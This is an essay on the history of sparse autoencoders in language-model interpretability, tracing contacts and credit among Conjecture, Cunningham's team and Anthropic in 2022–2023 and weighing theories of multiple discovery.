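The strength of the agreement between the two 2023 papers as evidence also depends on how independently the teams worked. Two teams can come to the problem separately, choose the method separately, run separate experiments, or produce evidence that no single mistake could have spoiled. For example, a team that rewrites another team's code and gets the same result has run its own experiment but taken the problem and the method from the other team.

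### Contacts between the groups, by date

All three groups worked on the problem that Elhage and colleagues had set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* in September 2022. Conjecture's report began with Anthropic's results on superposition and took its fallback, building models without superposition, from the same paper.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge also thanked Trenton Bricken for comments, cited his 2022 preprint and, in an appendix, tested its idea of training with noise. So by the time they published, they and Bricken knew about each other's experiments. The three did not say where Bricken worked, and he may not yet have joined Anthropic. They mentioned talking to "a couple of other researchers" who were working on the same problem, but did not name them.

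Bricken understood how sparse autoencoders work without Conjecture's help. His study of noise became a chapter of his Harvard dissertation, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025). He had trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units to remove noise from small colour photographs. He also used 256-number embeddings of the photographs to imitate a layer inside a deeper network. With enough noise, only a few hidden units responded to any one input.

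For comparison, Bricken trained networks with an L1 penalty and found that he had to hold the weight vectors at length 1. A wide ReLU layer, an L1 penalty and weight vectors of fixed length are the main parts of the autoencoders that all three groups later used on language models. But Bricken was studying why sparse activity arises, not trying to interpret a language model's features. The L1 comparison also may not have been in the 2022 preprint.

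The clearest sign of Conjecture's influence on Anthropic is the May 2023 note in which Tom Henighan and Chris Olah cited their worries about classical dictionary learning as reasons to favour Conjecture's kind of autoencoder. Their team therefore knew about Conjecture's work before it committed to the method.

On 2 June, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith wrote in *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models* that Bricken, by then at Anthropic, had also replicated the result on artificial data. They gave no date, but they called Adam Shai's replication the most recent, so Bricken's must have come earlier. They presented his experiment as a repetition of Conjecture's, not a separate discovery. He may have used Anthropic's first sparse autoencoder for it, since he wrote the team's first implementation, but no source connects that implementation to this experiment.

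The two teams that published in 2023 also read each other's drafts. Cunningham and colleagues thanked Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's paper, for feedback on earlier versions of theirs. Bricken and colleagues thanked Cunningham, Riggs Smith, Robert Huben and Aidan Ewart, which is everyone on the other team except Sharkey. Both teams thanked three OpenAI researchers, Steven Bills, William Saunders and Daniel Mossing, who had helped develop the scoring procedure that both teams used.

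Comments on a draft can improve the wording or prompt another check, but they usually come too late to determine the method, so these exchanges are weak evidence that either team took its approach from the other. They do show that the teams were in contact before both papers were final.

After Anthropic's paper appeared, Huben wrote in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both teams "follow the lead" of the interim report, but that he did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. He also had the impression that each team was surprised to learn of the other's work. This is hard to reconcile with the June post, because two of his co-authors already knew by then that Bricken had replicated the toy result. Perhaps the surprise came earlier, or the co-authors knew about a small experiment but not a large project on a language model.

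### How independent each pair was

| Pair | Problem | Choice of method | Experiments | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture and Cunningham's team | Not independent | Not independent | Mostly separate, though Sharkey took part in both | Shared assumptions in the artificial data; new evidence from public models |
| Conjecture and Anthropic | Not independent | Partly independent | Separate | Too little from Conjecture's language models to compare |
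| Cunningham's team and Anthropic | Not independent | Not independent, because both knew Conjecture's report | Separate | Largely separate, but with the same source of text and a similar scoring procedure |

The first pair is the easiest to judge because Cunningham and colleagues presented their work as building on the interim report, and Sharkey co-wrote both. Their replication on artificial data used new code, so a programming error in the original was unlikely to explain the result. But the replication could not show that real features resemble the artificial ones, because it used Conjecture's assumptions about how features combine.

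Their experiments on Pythia added independent evidence. Sharkey's supervision makes the two projects less independent, but Pythia is public, so outsiders could check the results without relying on him or on Conjecture's private code.

For Conjecture and Anthropic, the dispute is over the choice of method. Anthropic's claim to independence rests on what its team already knew. *Toy Models* had named dictionary learning as a possible solution, Bricken had studied sparse coding with one of its inventors, and several team members had experimented with classical methods. Anthropic's researchers also had their own reason to prefer autoencoders, which was that a classical algorithm might find features the language model cannot use. Conjecture had chosen the autoencoder because it was among the simplest and most scalable methods.

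Conjecture published a working example on artificial data while Anthropic was still comparing approaches. Bricken commented on that work and then replicated it, and his colleagues cited it when they weighed the alternatives. Anthropic might well have chosen sparse autoencoders without Conjecture's report, but its team knew about the report when it made the choice. The decision was therefore not fully independent, but calling it copying would ignore how much of the background Anthropic's researchers already had.

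Anthropic's later engineering owed less to Conjecture. Anthropic's team worked out most of the training recipe itself, though the tests that led to the pre-encoder bias drew on observations by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn. Conjecture's own results in language models had been inconclusive, so Anthropic's success supplied evidence that Conjecture had lacked rather than confirming an earlier finding.

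The Cunningham and Anthropic teams ran separate experiments, and no record shows that either took the method from the other. But both had seen the interim report, so they did not choose the method independently. One reader of Huben's post called the overlap a case of multiple discovery. That description fits the finding that sparse autoencoders produce readable features in trained language models, since each team reached it through its own experiments, but it does not fit the idea of trying the method.

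### How Anthropic described the earlier work

Bricken and colleagues wrote in their introduction that the interim reports had "independently investigated" sparse autoencoders in response to *Toy Models*. This describes the reports as independent of Anthropic but leaves open whether Anthropic worked independently of them. That description needs a small qualification, since Bricken had commented on the first report.

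In their related work section, Anthropic's researchers wrote that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", while Anthropic had been exploring it as one of several approaches. They also described their own autoencoder as similar to Sharkey's. These passages give Conjecture priority in pursuing the method, but do not date Anthropic's first experiments or make clear whether what Anthropic had been exploring was sparse autoencoders or dictionary learning in general.

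Bricken's dissertation, which reprints the paper as a chapter, lists the interim reports by author and year. They are Conjecture's report and five posts by members of Cunningham's team. Bricken and colleagues treated all six as one "parallel investigation" that ended in the Cunningham paper. This is understandable because Sharkey took part in both projects. But the grouping obscures that Conjecture published nine months before the Cunningham paper, and that two of the report's three authors, Braun and Millidge, did not coauthor the later work.

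In the same section, Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey's team had applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer, but the model in the interim report had six layers. The error makes Conjecture's experiment look more like Anthropic's than it was. The sentence also credits Conjecture with identifying a large, overcomplete set of features. Sharkey and his co-authors had claimed less than that, because they were unsure whether they had found the model's features at all. Both statements reappear unchanged in the dissertation 17 months later.

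### Sharkey's estimate of what the report changed

About a year after its publication, Sharkey commented below the interim report that it had probably saved the "Anthropic/superposition" research agenda between 0.1 months (about three days) and 4 months. If the report saved *Towards Monosemanticity* the full 4 months, the paper would have appeared in February 2024 without it, instead of October 2023.

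Sharkey did not explain how he reached these figures, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the report. He also had a reason to rate its influence highly, because Conjecture had been criticized for its policy of publishing quick, unpolished results, and he argued that two teams' use of the report partly justified the policy. Even so, his upper figure is modest and implies that he expected others to reach the same point soon, which is consistent with how much Anthropic's researchers already knew.

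The answer is different for Cunningham's team, whose project began as a replication of the report. Some of them might have come to sparse autoencoders by another route, but without the report the September paper would probably not have taken the form it did. An estimate of the report's effect on the whole field averages over one team whose work it may have sped up and another whose project it started.

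Sharkey called the two 2023 papers "parallel works" that had used the method in his post, or a slight modification of it. This fits the dates better than most later summaries do, because the papers were parallel to each other and both teams knew of the interim report while they worked. His description leaves out what Bricken knew beforehand, but it credits Conjecture only with identifying the method for this purpose, not with inventing it.

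### Credit from 2024 to 2026

Confusion about the order of events began early. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong apparently took Conjecture's report for a reproduction of Anthropic's results, which came out almost ten months later. Sharkey objected that neither the report nor the Cunningham paper was a reproduction. The reviewer apologised, admitted mixing up the dates and was "more impressed" with the report as a result. The revised review called the report an early paper that Anthropic "then built on". This is much more accurate, though it makes Anthropic's debt to the report sound larger and simpler than the record shows.

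The teams did not stay separate. Hoagy Cunningham co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published on 21 May 2024, so he had joined its work within eight months of his own team's preprint. Jonathan Marcus, whom Bricken and colleagues had thanked as an outside reader in 2023, also co-wrote it. These moves make it easier for later readers to mistake the earlier work for a single Anthropic project, but they don't show how independent the teams were in 2023.

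The most clearly mistaken account is a Stanford AI Lab post about the lab's fast version of a classical algorithm. The post is undated but cites a 2025 conference paper. It says dictionary learning was "first proposed for this problem by Bricken et al. in 2023". But Elhage and colleagues had already proposed it in *Toy Models*, which the post cites for the superposition hypothesis, and Conjecture had tried it in 2022. Yun and colleagues had applied dictionary learning to a transformer even earlier, though not to undo superposition.

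The Stanford researchers also quote Anthropic's reasons for choosing a sparse autoencoder over classical methods. The quotation does not include the original paper's acknowledgement, two sentences earlier, that the design resembles Sharkey's.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic had discovered "in parallel with others" that sparse autoencoders could find clearer concepts in a model, and he described them as an existing technique from signal processing. He did not name the others, and he warned that his short history was incomplete and reflected what he had seen at his own employers.

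In the introduction to his dissertation, Bricken wrote that "we introduce 'sparse autoencoders'" as a way of undoing superposition. In the same introduction, he lists sparse autoencoders among existing methods and cites Makhzani and Frey's work from a decade earlier, and in the chapter on language models he keeps the paragraph that credits Sharkey. Read alone, though, the sentence sounds like a claim to have invented them. It is defensible only if "introduce" means presenting the method to the dissertation's readers, because Conjecture had already used it for the same purpose.

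Bricken went further on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, where Dwarkesh Patel asked him to explain mechanistic interpretability from the beginning. He said that *Towards Monosemanticity* "introduces what are called sparse autoencoders", and he named no other group in his history of the method. He also misstated several details. He said that the model had two layers when it had one, that the largest dictionary had 16,000 features when it had 131,072, and that the paper came nine months after *Toy Models* when the gap was almost thirteen. These errors suggest that he was giving a simplified summary from memory, not making a considered claim of priority. Still, listeners who knew nothing else about the subject would have concluded that Anthropic invented the method.

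Bricken had been more generous to his predecessors a year earlier, in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel told him that people in the field regarded the work as its biggest step forward, but Bricken attributed his success largely to luck and timing. He said that Bruno Olshausen had "basically invented sparse coding", which was "literally what we've been doing since". This correctly credits neuroscience with the mathematical idea but leaves out the people who first tried sparse autoencoders on language models.

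Daniel Filan introduced Sharkey as "most well-known for his early work on sparse autoencoders" when he interviewed him in June 2025 for episode 41 of AXRP. "Early" is accurate whether one counts from Conjecture's report or from the whole history of the method. By the time of the interview, Sharkey had left Apollo Research for the interpretability company Goodfire.

The interview was about a different method. Sharkey and his colleagues, including Dan Braun, who co-wrote the interim report, had proposed splitting a network's parameters into simple parts instead of its activations. Sharkey said that thinking about the conceptual and practical problems of sparse autoencoders had led him there, and that he felt "much more satisfied" with the new direction. So within three years, two of the three people who first applied sparse autoencoders to language models were looking for a replacement.

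Formal citations have preserved more of the work's history than most of the short accounts, because a reference list can include several sources. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites both the Cunningham paper and Conjecture's forum post, more than three years after the post appeared. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites both the Cunningham team's work and Anthropic's, but lists the former under Huben's name. It also dates both papers to October 2023, which obscures the fact that the Cunningham team's preprint appeared 19 days before Anthropic's paper.

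## Why several groups reached the method at once

Researchers had the tools to train a sparse autoencoder on a language model years before Conjecture did it. Fast sparse autoencoders for images existed by 2013 and transformers by 2017. Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to BERT in 2021, but hardly anyone followed them. Then three groups published within ten months, from December 2022 to October 2023. An explanation has to cover both why it took so long and why the three groups then published so close together.

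Coincidence is possible but unlikely. If three groups had each picked a month at random from 2019 to 2023, the chance that all three would fall within ten months of one another would be about 7%. The groups' citations and acknowledgements also show that their timing was not independent.

### What theories of multiple discovery predict

Sociologists call such a cluster a multiple discovery, or a "multiple". For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both proposed natural selection. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases in "Are inventions inevitable?". The sociologist Robert Merton stated the hypothesis behind such lists in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), which is that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators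 turn their attention to the problem. In 1961 he had gone further, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so that a discovery made only once needs a special explanation.

The dates fit Merton's two conditions. The knowledge and tools had existed for years, and *Toy Models of Superposition* drew researchers' attention to the problem in September 2022. But Merton's definition of multiple discovery also requires the discoverers to work independently, and these groups were only partly independent.

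The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton gives chance a larger role. He treats scientific creativity as a process of chance combination, which logic, genius and the spirit of the times can help or constrain. The mathematical version assumes that many people could hit on an idea and that each is unlikely to. The number of independent discoverers, k, then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

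Here μ is the average number of discoverers per idea. If μ is 1, researchers miss 37% of the ideas. Of the ideas they find, 58% have one discoverer, 29% have two and 13% have three or more. On this view, researchers normally miss some ideas, so the wait after 2021 needs no special explanation, but three groups should rarely find the same idea.

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested the Poisson model against four collections of multiples. It failed on all four because large clusters were much more common than it predicts. That would make sense if discoveries are not independent, since whatever draws one extra team to a problem can draw several. One collection counted papers as multiples if they had displaced the same earlier paper, so a common ancestor was part of the definition. The other three collections, which were Merton's list, a longer one by Simonton, and records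 of protein structures, did not depend on that definition and had the same long tail.

One case can't show which statistical distribution simultaneous inventions follow, but the events of 2022 and 2023 look more like several responses to the same earlier work than like independent inventions.

### A shared problem, and the wait after 2021

The obvious precursor is *Toy Models*, which described the problem and listed dictionary learning among the remedies. Conjecture's report, published three months later, took its problem from that paper, as did all the later work. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), a history of the field adapted from a talk into a blog post, Lee Sharkey writes that *Toy Models* "sparked the search for a practical solution".

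The superposition hypothesis was older than *Toy Models*. By Sharkey's account, Chris Olah was stressing in 2018 that polysemantic neurons were an obstacle to interpretability, and he and his colleagues probably first proposed superposition as the cause that year. There wasn't much visible progress for several years afterward, so naming the problem was not enough to start a search. *Toy Models* added small networks in which anyone could watch superposition appear, and a short list of things to try.

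This also best explains why so little happened after the BERT study. Yun and colleagues offered dictionary learning as a way to visualise a transformer, not to undo superposition, so a reader in 2021 could find the factors interesting and still have no pressing use for them. After September 2022, a reader who accepted the superposition hypothesis had a reason to want this kind of decomposition.

Practical obstacles probably contributed. The algorithm that Yun and colleagues used was slow, and nobody yet had an automatic way to compare hundreds of factors with hundreds of neurons. The blogger credwood did notice their paper and tried to build on it, but lacked the computing power.

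Later histories of the field give the BERT study only a minor role. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a sign that representations may span several layers. Its account of how researchers came to dictionary learning instead cites Anthropic's work on superposition, Conjecture's report and the two 2023 papers. In his blog post, Sharkey cites the BERT study alongside Olshausen and Field's work to show that the method was already well known in neuroscience.

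Having the same problem does not explain why the groups reached the same method, because *Toy Models* offered dictionary learning as only one of three remedies and left open which algorithm to use.

### The inheritance from neuroscience

Sharkey's blog post suggests that interpretability researchers inherited the answer from older fields. He argues that mechanistic interpretability takes almost all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the tradition of modelling the mind with simple networks. These include sparse coding, as well as the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can spread over many neurons, and that several representations can overlap. Collecting the inputs that excite a neuron most is roughly what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with real neurons in 1959, and switching off part of a network resembles cooling or burning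 part of a brain.

On this account, the field caused its own problems by borrowing too little from neuroscience. Neuroscientists had known since perhaps 1998 that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which they called "mixed selectivity". Interpretability researchers nevertheless treated single neurons as meaningful units, and had to change their approach when they found polysemantic ones. The field then caught up with neuroscience by using sparse autoencoders.

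The researchers' backgrounds give the neuroscience explanation some support. Trenton Bricken had studied sparse coding with Bruno Olshausen before he wrote Anthropic's first sparse autoencoder. At Conjecture, Beren Millidge had written his doctoral thesis on machine learning and neuroscience, and Sharkey says the neuroscience view feels natural to him because of how he came into the field. Hoagy Cunningham and his colleagues didn't need such a background, since they took the method from the interim report. So only the choices at Conjecture and Anthropic need explaining, and someone in or close to neuroscience took part in both.

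Sharkey calls his history "vague and handwavy" and accepts that others may reasonably see the field as a branch of machine learning. Sparse autoencoders were easy to find there too. Makhzani and Frey, whom he lists under neuroscience, tested their version by classifying images, and Andrew Ng taught the subject to computer science students. Conjecture said it chose an autoencoder for engineering reasons: it was simple and scaled well. A background in neuroscience may have made sparse coding come to mind sooner, but people could also learn about it through machine learning.

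Knowledge of sparse coding also doesn't explain why the method appeared when it did. Olshausen, one of the inventors of sparse coding, co-wrote the BERT study, so he was already working on transformers in 2021. If knowing the technique had been enough, the search for features in superposition could have started then.

Bricken's route depended heavily on luck. He entered graduate school to apply machine learning to protein design, and drifted into computational neuroscience, where, as he told Patel, he had "no business". He thinks that without his chance meeting with Tristan Hume, he would probably still have applied to Anthropic, but at least a year later. He could then have arrived after *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in October 2023.

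Simonton's theory emphasises this kind of accident, but its effect on the method is harder to judge, because several of Bricken's colleagues had also experimented with sparse autoencoders and the team might have settled on them without him. In the same conversation, Patel pointed out that people tend to describe their own success as a series of accidents and other people's as inevitable.

### Open models, cheap training and failed alternatives

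By mid-2023, the work had also become easier. Researchers could use the public Pythia models and the Pile, OpenAI had released its automatic scoring procedure in May, and training a small autoencoder took little compute.

These conditions cannot explain the first report, because Conjecture did the work before it had access to Pythia or the scoring procedure. Anthropic had enough staff and computing power to work without public models. Limited computing power did not make the work impossible in 2021, since Yun and colleagues had needed only one consumer graphics card.

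The new resources explain how a small team with grants and donated computing time could publish 19 days before a well-funded company. The scoring procedure may also have helped bring the two papers close together in time. Both teams needed to show that features were easier to describe than neurons, and both used versions of this procedure, which had not existed until May. Without it, each team would have had to rely much more on human judgement, and Cunningham's comparison with four alternatives would have taken a great deal of work.

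Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues say that researchers looked for a new method because of superposition and the failure of dimensionality reduction to deal with it. But researchers had known all along that dimensionality reduction can return no more directions than there are dimensions. That limit became a reason to abandon such methods only when people began to believe that networks had more features than dimensions, so this explanation also depends on *Toy Models*.

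Anthropic's team gave up on building models without superposition, which helps explain why it committed to dictionary learning in 2023. Disappointment with that approach doesn't explain why Conjecture tried dictionary learning first, because in December 2022 Conjecture's team still found the approach attractive for the largest models.

### Contemporaries outside the three groups

If the problem and the tools were available to everyone, other teams should have been working on it too. Two papers from October 2023 describe similar work, but they relate to the main story in very different ways.

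Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, changed the language model itself. They gave each layer a "codebook", a list of learned vectors called codes. When the layer produces an activation vector a, the model compares a with every code and replaces it with the sum of the k codes that point in the most similar directions:

a → Σᵢ∈S cᵢ

Here S is the set of k chosen codes. Each code is either on or off. The team inserted these codebooks into trained transformers, then trained the transformers further so they could learn to work with such a coarse signal.

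For a test with known features, they trained a four-layer transformer on sequences generated by a machine with 100 states. Each MLP layer had only 128 neurons, but the codes distinguished both the states and 686 combinations of a state and a digit. Codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When the team swapped the codes for one state with those for another, the transformer's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state.

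In a language model with 410 million parameters, codes responded to topics and parts of speech, and switching on a topic's code could steer the generated text towards that topic. But with eight codes active in each attention codebook, the model's loss rose from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

Tamkin and colleagues cite *Toy Models* for the problem of superposition, so they drew on the same source as the other groups. But their method, at least, seems to have been developed separately. It came from vector quantisation, a technique for compressing signals, rather than from sparse coding. Tamkin had also done the work at Stanford, although he was at Anthropic by the time the paper appeared.

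The team also tried something closer to a sparse autoencoder. In preliminary experiments, they left the language model unchanged and trained only the codebooks to reconstruct its activations. The results were much worse, probably because a code is either on or off and can't record how strongly a feature is present, as an autoencoder can. The team went back to training the model as well. This supports Simonton's view that success was not automatic, since a capable team started from the same problem, came close to the successful method and abandoned it.

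In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) used sparse autoencoders to study models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. They wanted to know whether a model had learned the preferences behind the ratings. They trained autoencoders on the five MLP layers that had changed most during this stage, then trained simple classifiers and regression models on the autoencoders' outputs to predict the feedback.

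Their autoencoders used ReLU, an L1 penalty and tied weights, and they say they based these choices partly on tests by Sharkey's and Cunningham's teams. Their work was therefore an early application of the method rather than an independent discovery. By then the method also needed little compute. Training autoencoders for all five layers took about four hours on a single data-centre graphics card.

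In 2018, Olah and colleagues split the activations of image classifiers into parts using non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes each activation vector as a sum of non-negative amounts of learned patterns. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues class this as a form of dimensionality reduction, which does not address superposition. The 2018 work does show that some of the people who later worked on dictionary learning at Anthropic were looking for units larger than the neuron well before 2022.

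### Contact and the similarity of the designs

The codebook paper is a rough comparison for judging how much direct contact mattered. Tamkin and colleagues worked on the same problem as the three main groups but chose a different tool. Conjecture, Anthropic and Cunningham's team read one another's work and ended up with nearly the same autoencoder. *Toy Models* may therefore explain why people looked for a solution, and contact may explain why so many of them chose the same one. One comparison is weak evidence, though, and Bricken had already used the autoencoder's main parts in his work on noise.

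Studies of science in wartime also suggest that researchers make the same discoveries partly because they are in contact. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reports that when the First World War cut researchers off from colleagues on the other side, the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year of the war. The work of Soviet and American mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and could find no one in America to help, then learned in 1990 that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such questions.

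Contact between the groups almost completely explains the Cunningham project, which began as a replication, and partly explains Anthropic's decision. It does not explain where the idea came from, since somebody had to try it first. By this reasoning, the groups made at most two independent decisions to try sparse autoencoders on a language model, and the later one was only partly independent.

### Whether any one team was critical

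A commenter on Robert Huben's *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* took the overlap as evidence of a period of multiple discovery. The commenter inferred that many teams were racing to make easy discoveries, that "no one team is critical", and that slowing research would require stopping all the teams.

Most research is less likely to be duplicated than this case suggests. Clancy reviewed estimates of how often scientists find that someone else has published their result first. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said this had happened to them at least once, but only 1.2% said it had happened to their current project. Assuming projects were half finished on average, Clancy put the risk at about 2.5% per project. A much later study of protein structures found that 2.9% involved more than one team. If the chance that someone else will publish an idea is 2% to 3% a year,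 then more likely than not, nobody else will publish it in the next 20 years.

When people can see in advance that an idea is important, more of them work on it, so someone else is more likely to find it if one group doesn't. For example, more teams study proteins that look likely to earn many citations. Clancy suggests that such ideas have a 10% chance of being found each year, which would leave only a 12% chance that nobody finds them within 20 years. Sparse autoencoders became such an idea after *Toy Models* explained how valuable a solution to superposition would be.

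But a chance of 10% a year still means that losing a team would usually cost more than a year. Sharkey's estimate of what the interim report saved implies far more redundancy than that. Take his upper figure of four months as the average wait for a replacement, and assume that the chance stays constant over time. The probability that someone else would have got there within a year is then

1 − e^(−12/4) ≈ 95%

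This probability is based on one participant's guess, not on a measurement. If he was right, many people must have been working on the problem.

The commenter's claim can also be checked team by team. Anthropic would probably have published much the same paper at about the same time without Cunningham's team. If Anthropic had not published its 2023 paper, readers would still have had the Cunningham team's evidence from Pythia that sparse autoencoders find readable features. Neither team was critical to that basic finding, although each ran important tests that the other did not.

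Anthropic would probably have reached the method without Conjecture, but Cunningham and his colleagues would have had nothing to replicate. Much of the redundancy that the commenter noticed in October 2023 existed because Conjecture had published in December 2022.

Anthropic's *Toy Models* was the hardest contribution to replace. Others had known about polysemantic neurons and superposition for years without finding a way forward, and every later group started from that paper. If the Anthropic team had stopped work in early 2022, all of the later projects might have been long delayed. The commenter's inference therefore holds for the last step, which took few resources and was clearly worth trying, but not for the work that made it look worth trying. One method that took few resources in a small research field is also weak support for a claim about slowing research in general.

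### The case for publishing early

Conjecture could have this influence because it published before it had a convincing result on a language model. Its policy at the time was to favour what Sharkey called "quick, scrappy results that optimize for impact rather than rigour". He thought the criticism of this policy was undeserved. He argues that two teams were able to take the results in complementary directions at the same time, and that such benefits take a long time to become visible.

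The dates support him. Conjecture's first encouraging results from a language model appeared on 30 April 2023, more than four months after the interim report. If Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had waited for these results before publishing, Anthropic's team would have had little or no time to take the method into account in its May note, and Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith could hardly have finished their replication by 2 June.

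Like Conjecture, Anthropic and Cunningham's team posted unfinished work. Anthropic's updates described experiments that might come to nothing, and Cunningham's team published its results in a series of short posts over the summer. The groups may have found this openness easier because they did not treat one another mainly as rivals. Merton observed that few scientists stay calm when they learn that their best work is "just" another discovery of what others have found, but Huben welcomed the overlap as a replication. Merton also saw that multiple independent discoveries help confirm a finding and make other scientists more likely to take it up quickly.

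Critics of quick publication can point to problems in the same report. Its estimate of the number of features misled many readers, and later researchers had to discover and undo its scaling of the L1 penalty. Because Conjecture kept its code private, they also had to write their own before they could check anything. Slower, more careful work might have avoided some of these problems.

Most of the report's benefit came from its experiment on artificial data, which had a clear result and which Bricken, Cunningham and Riggs Smith all replicated. Most of the problems came from the language-model results. Sharkey later wrote that leaving those out, or at least the specific number, could have prevented the misunderstanding. The artificial-data results, which other researchers built on first, would still have been available in December 2022.
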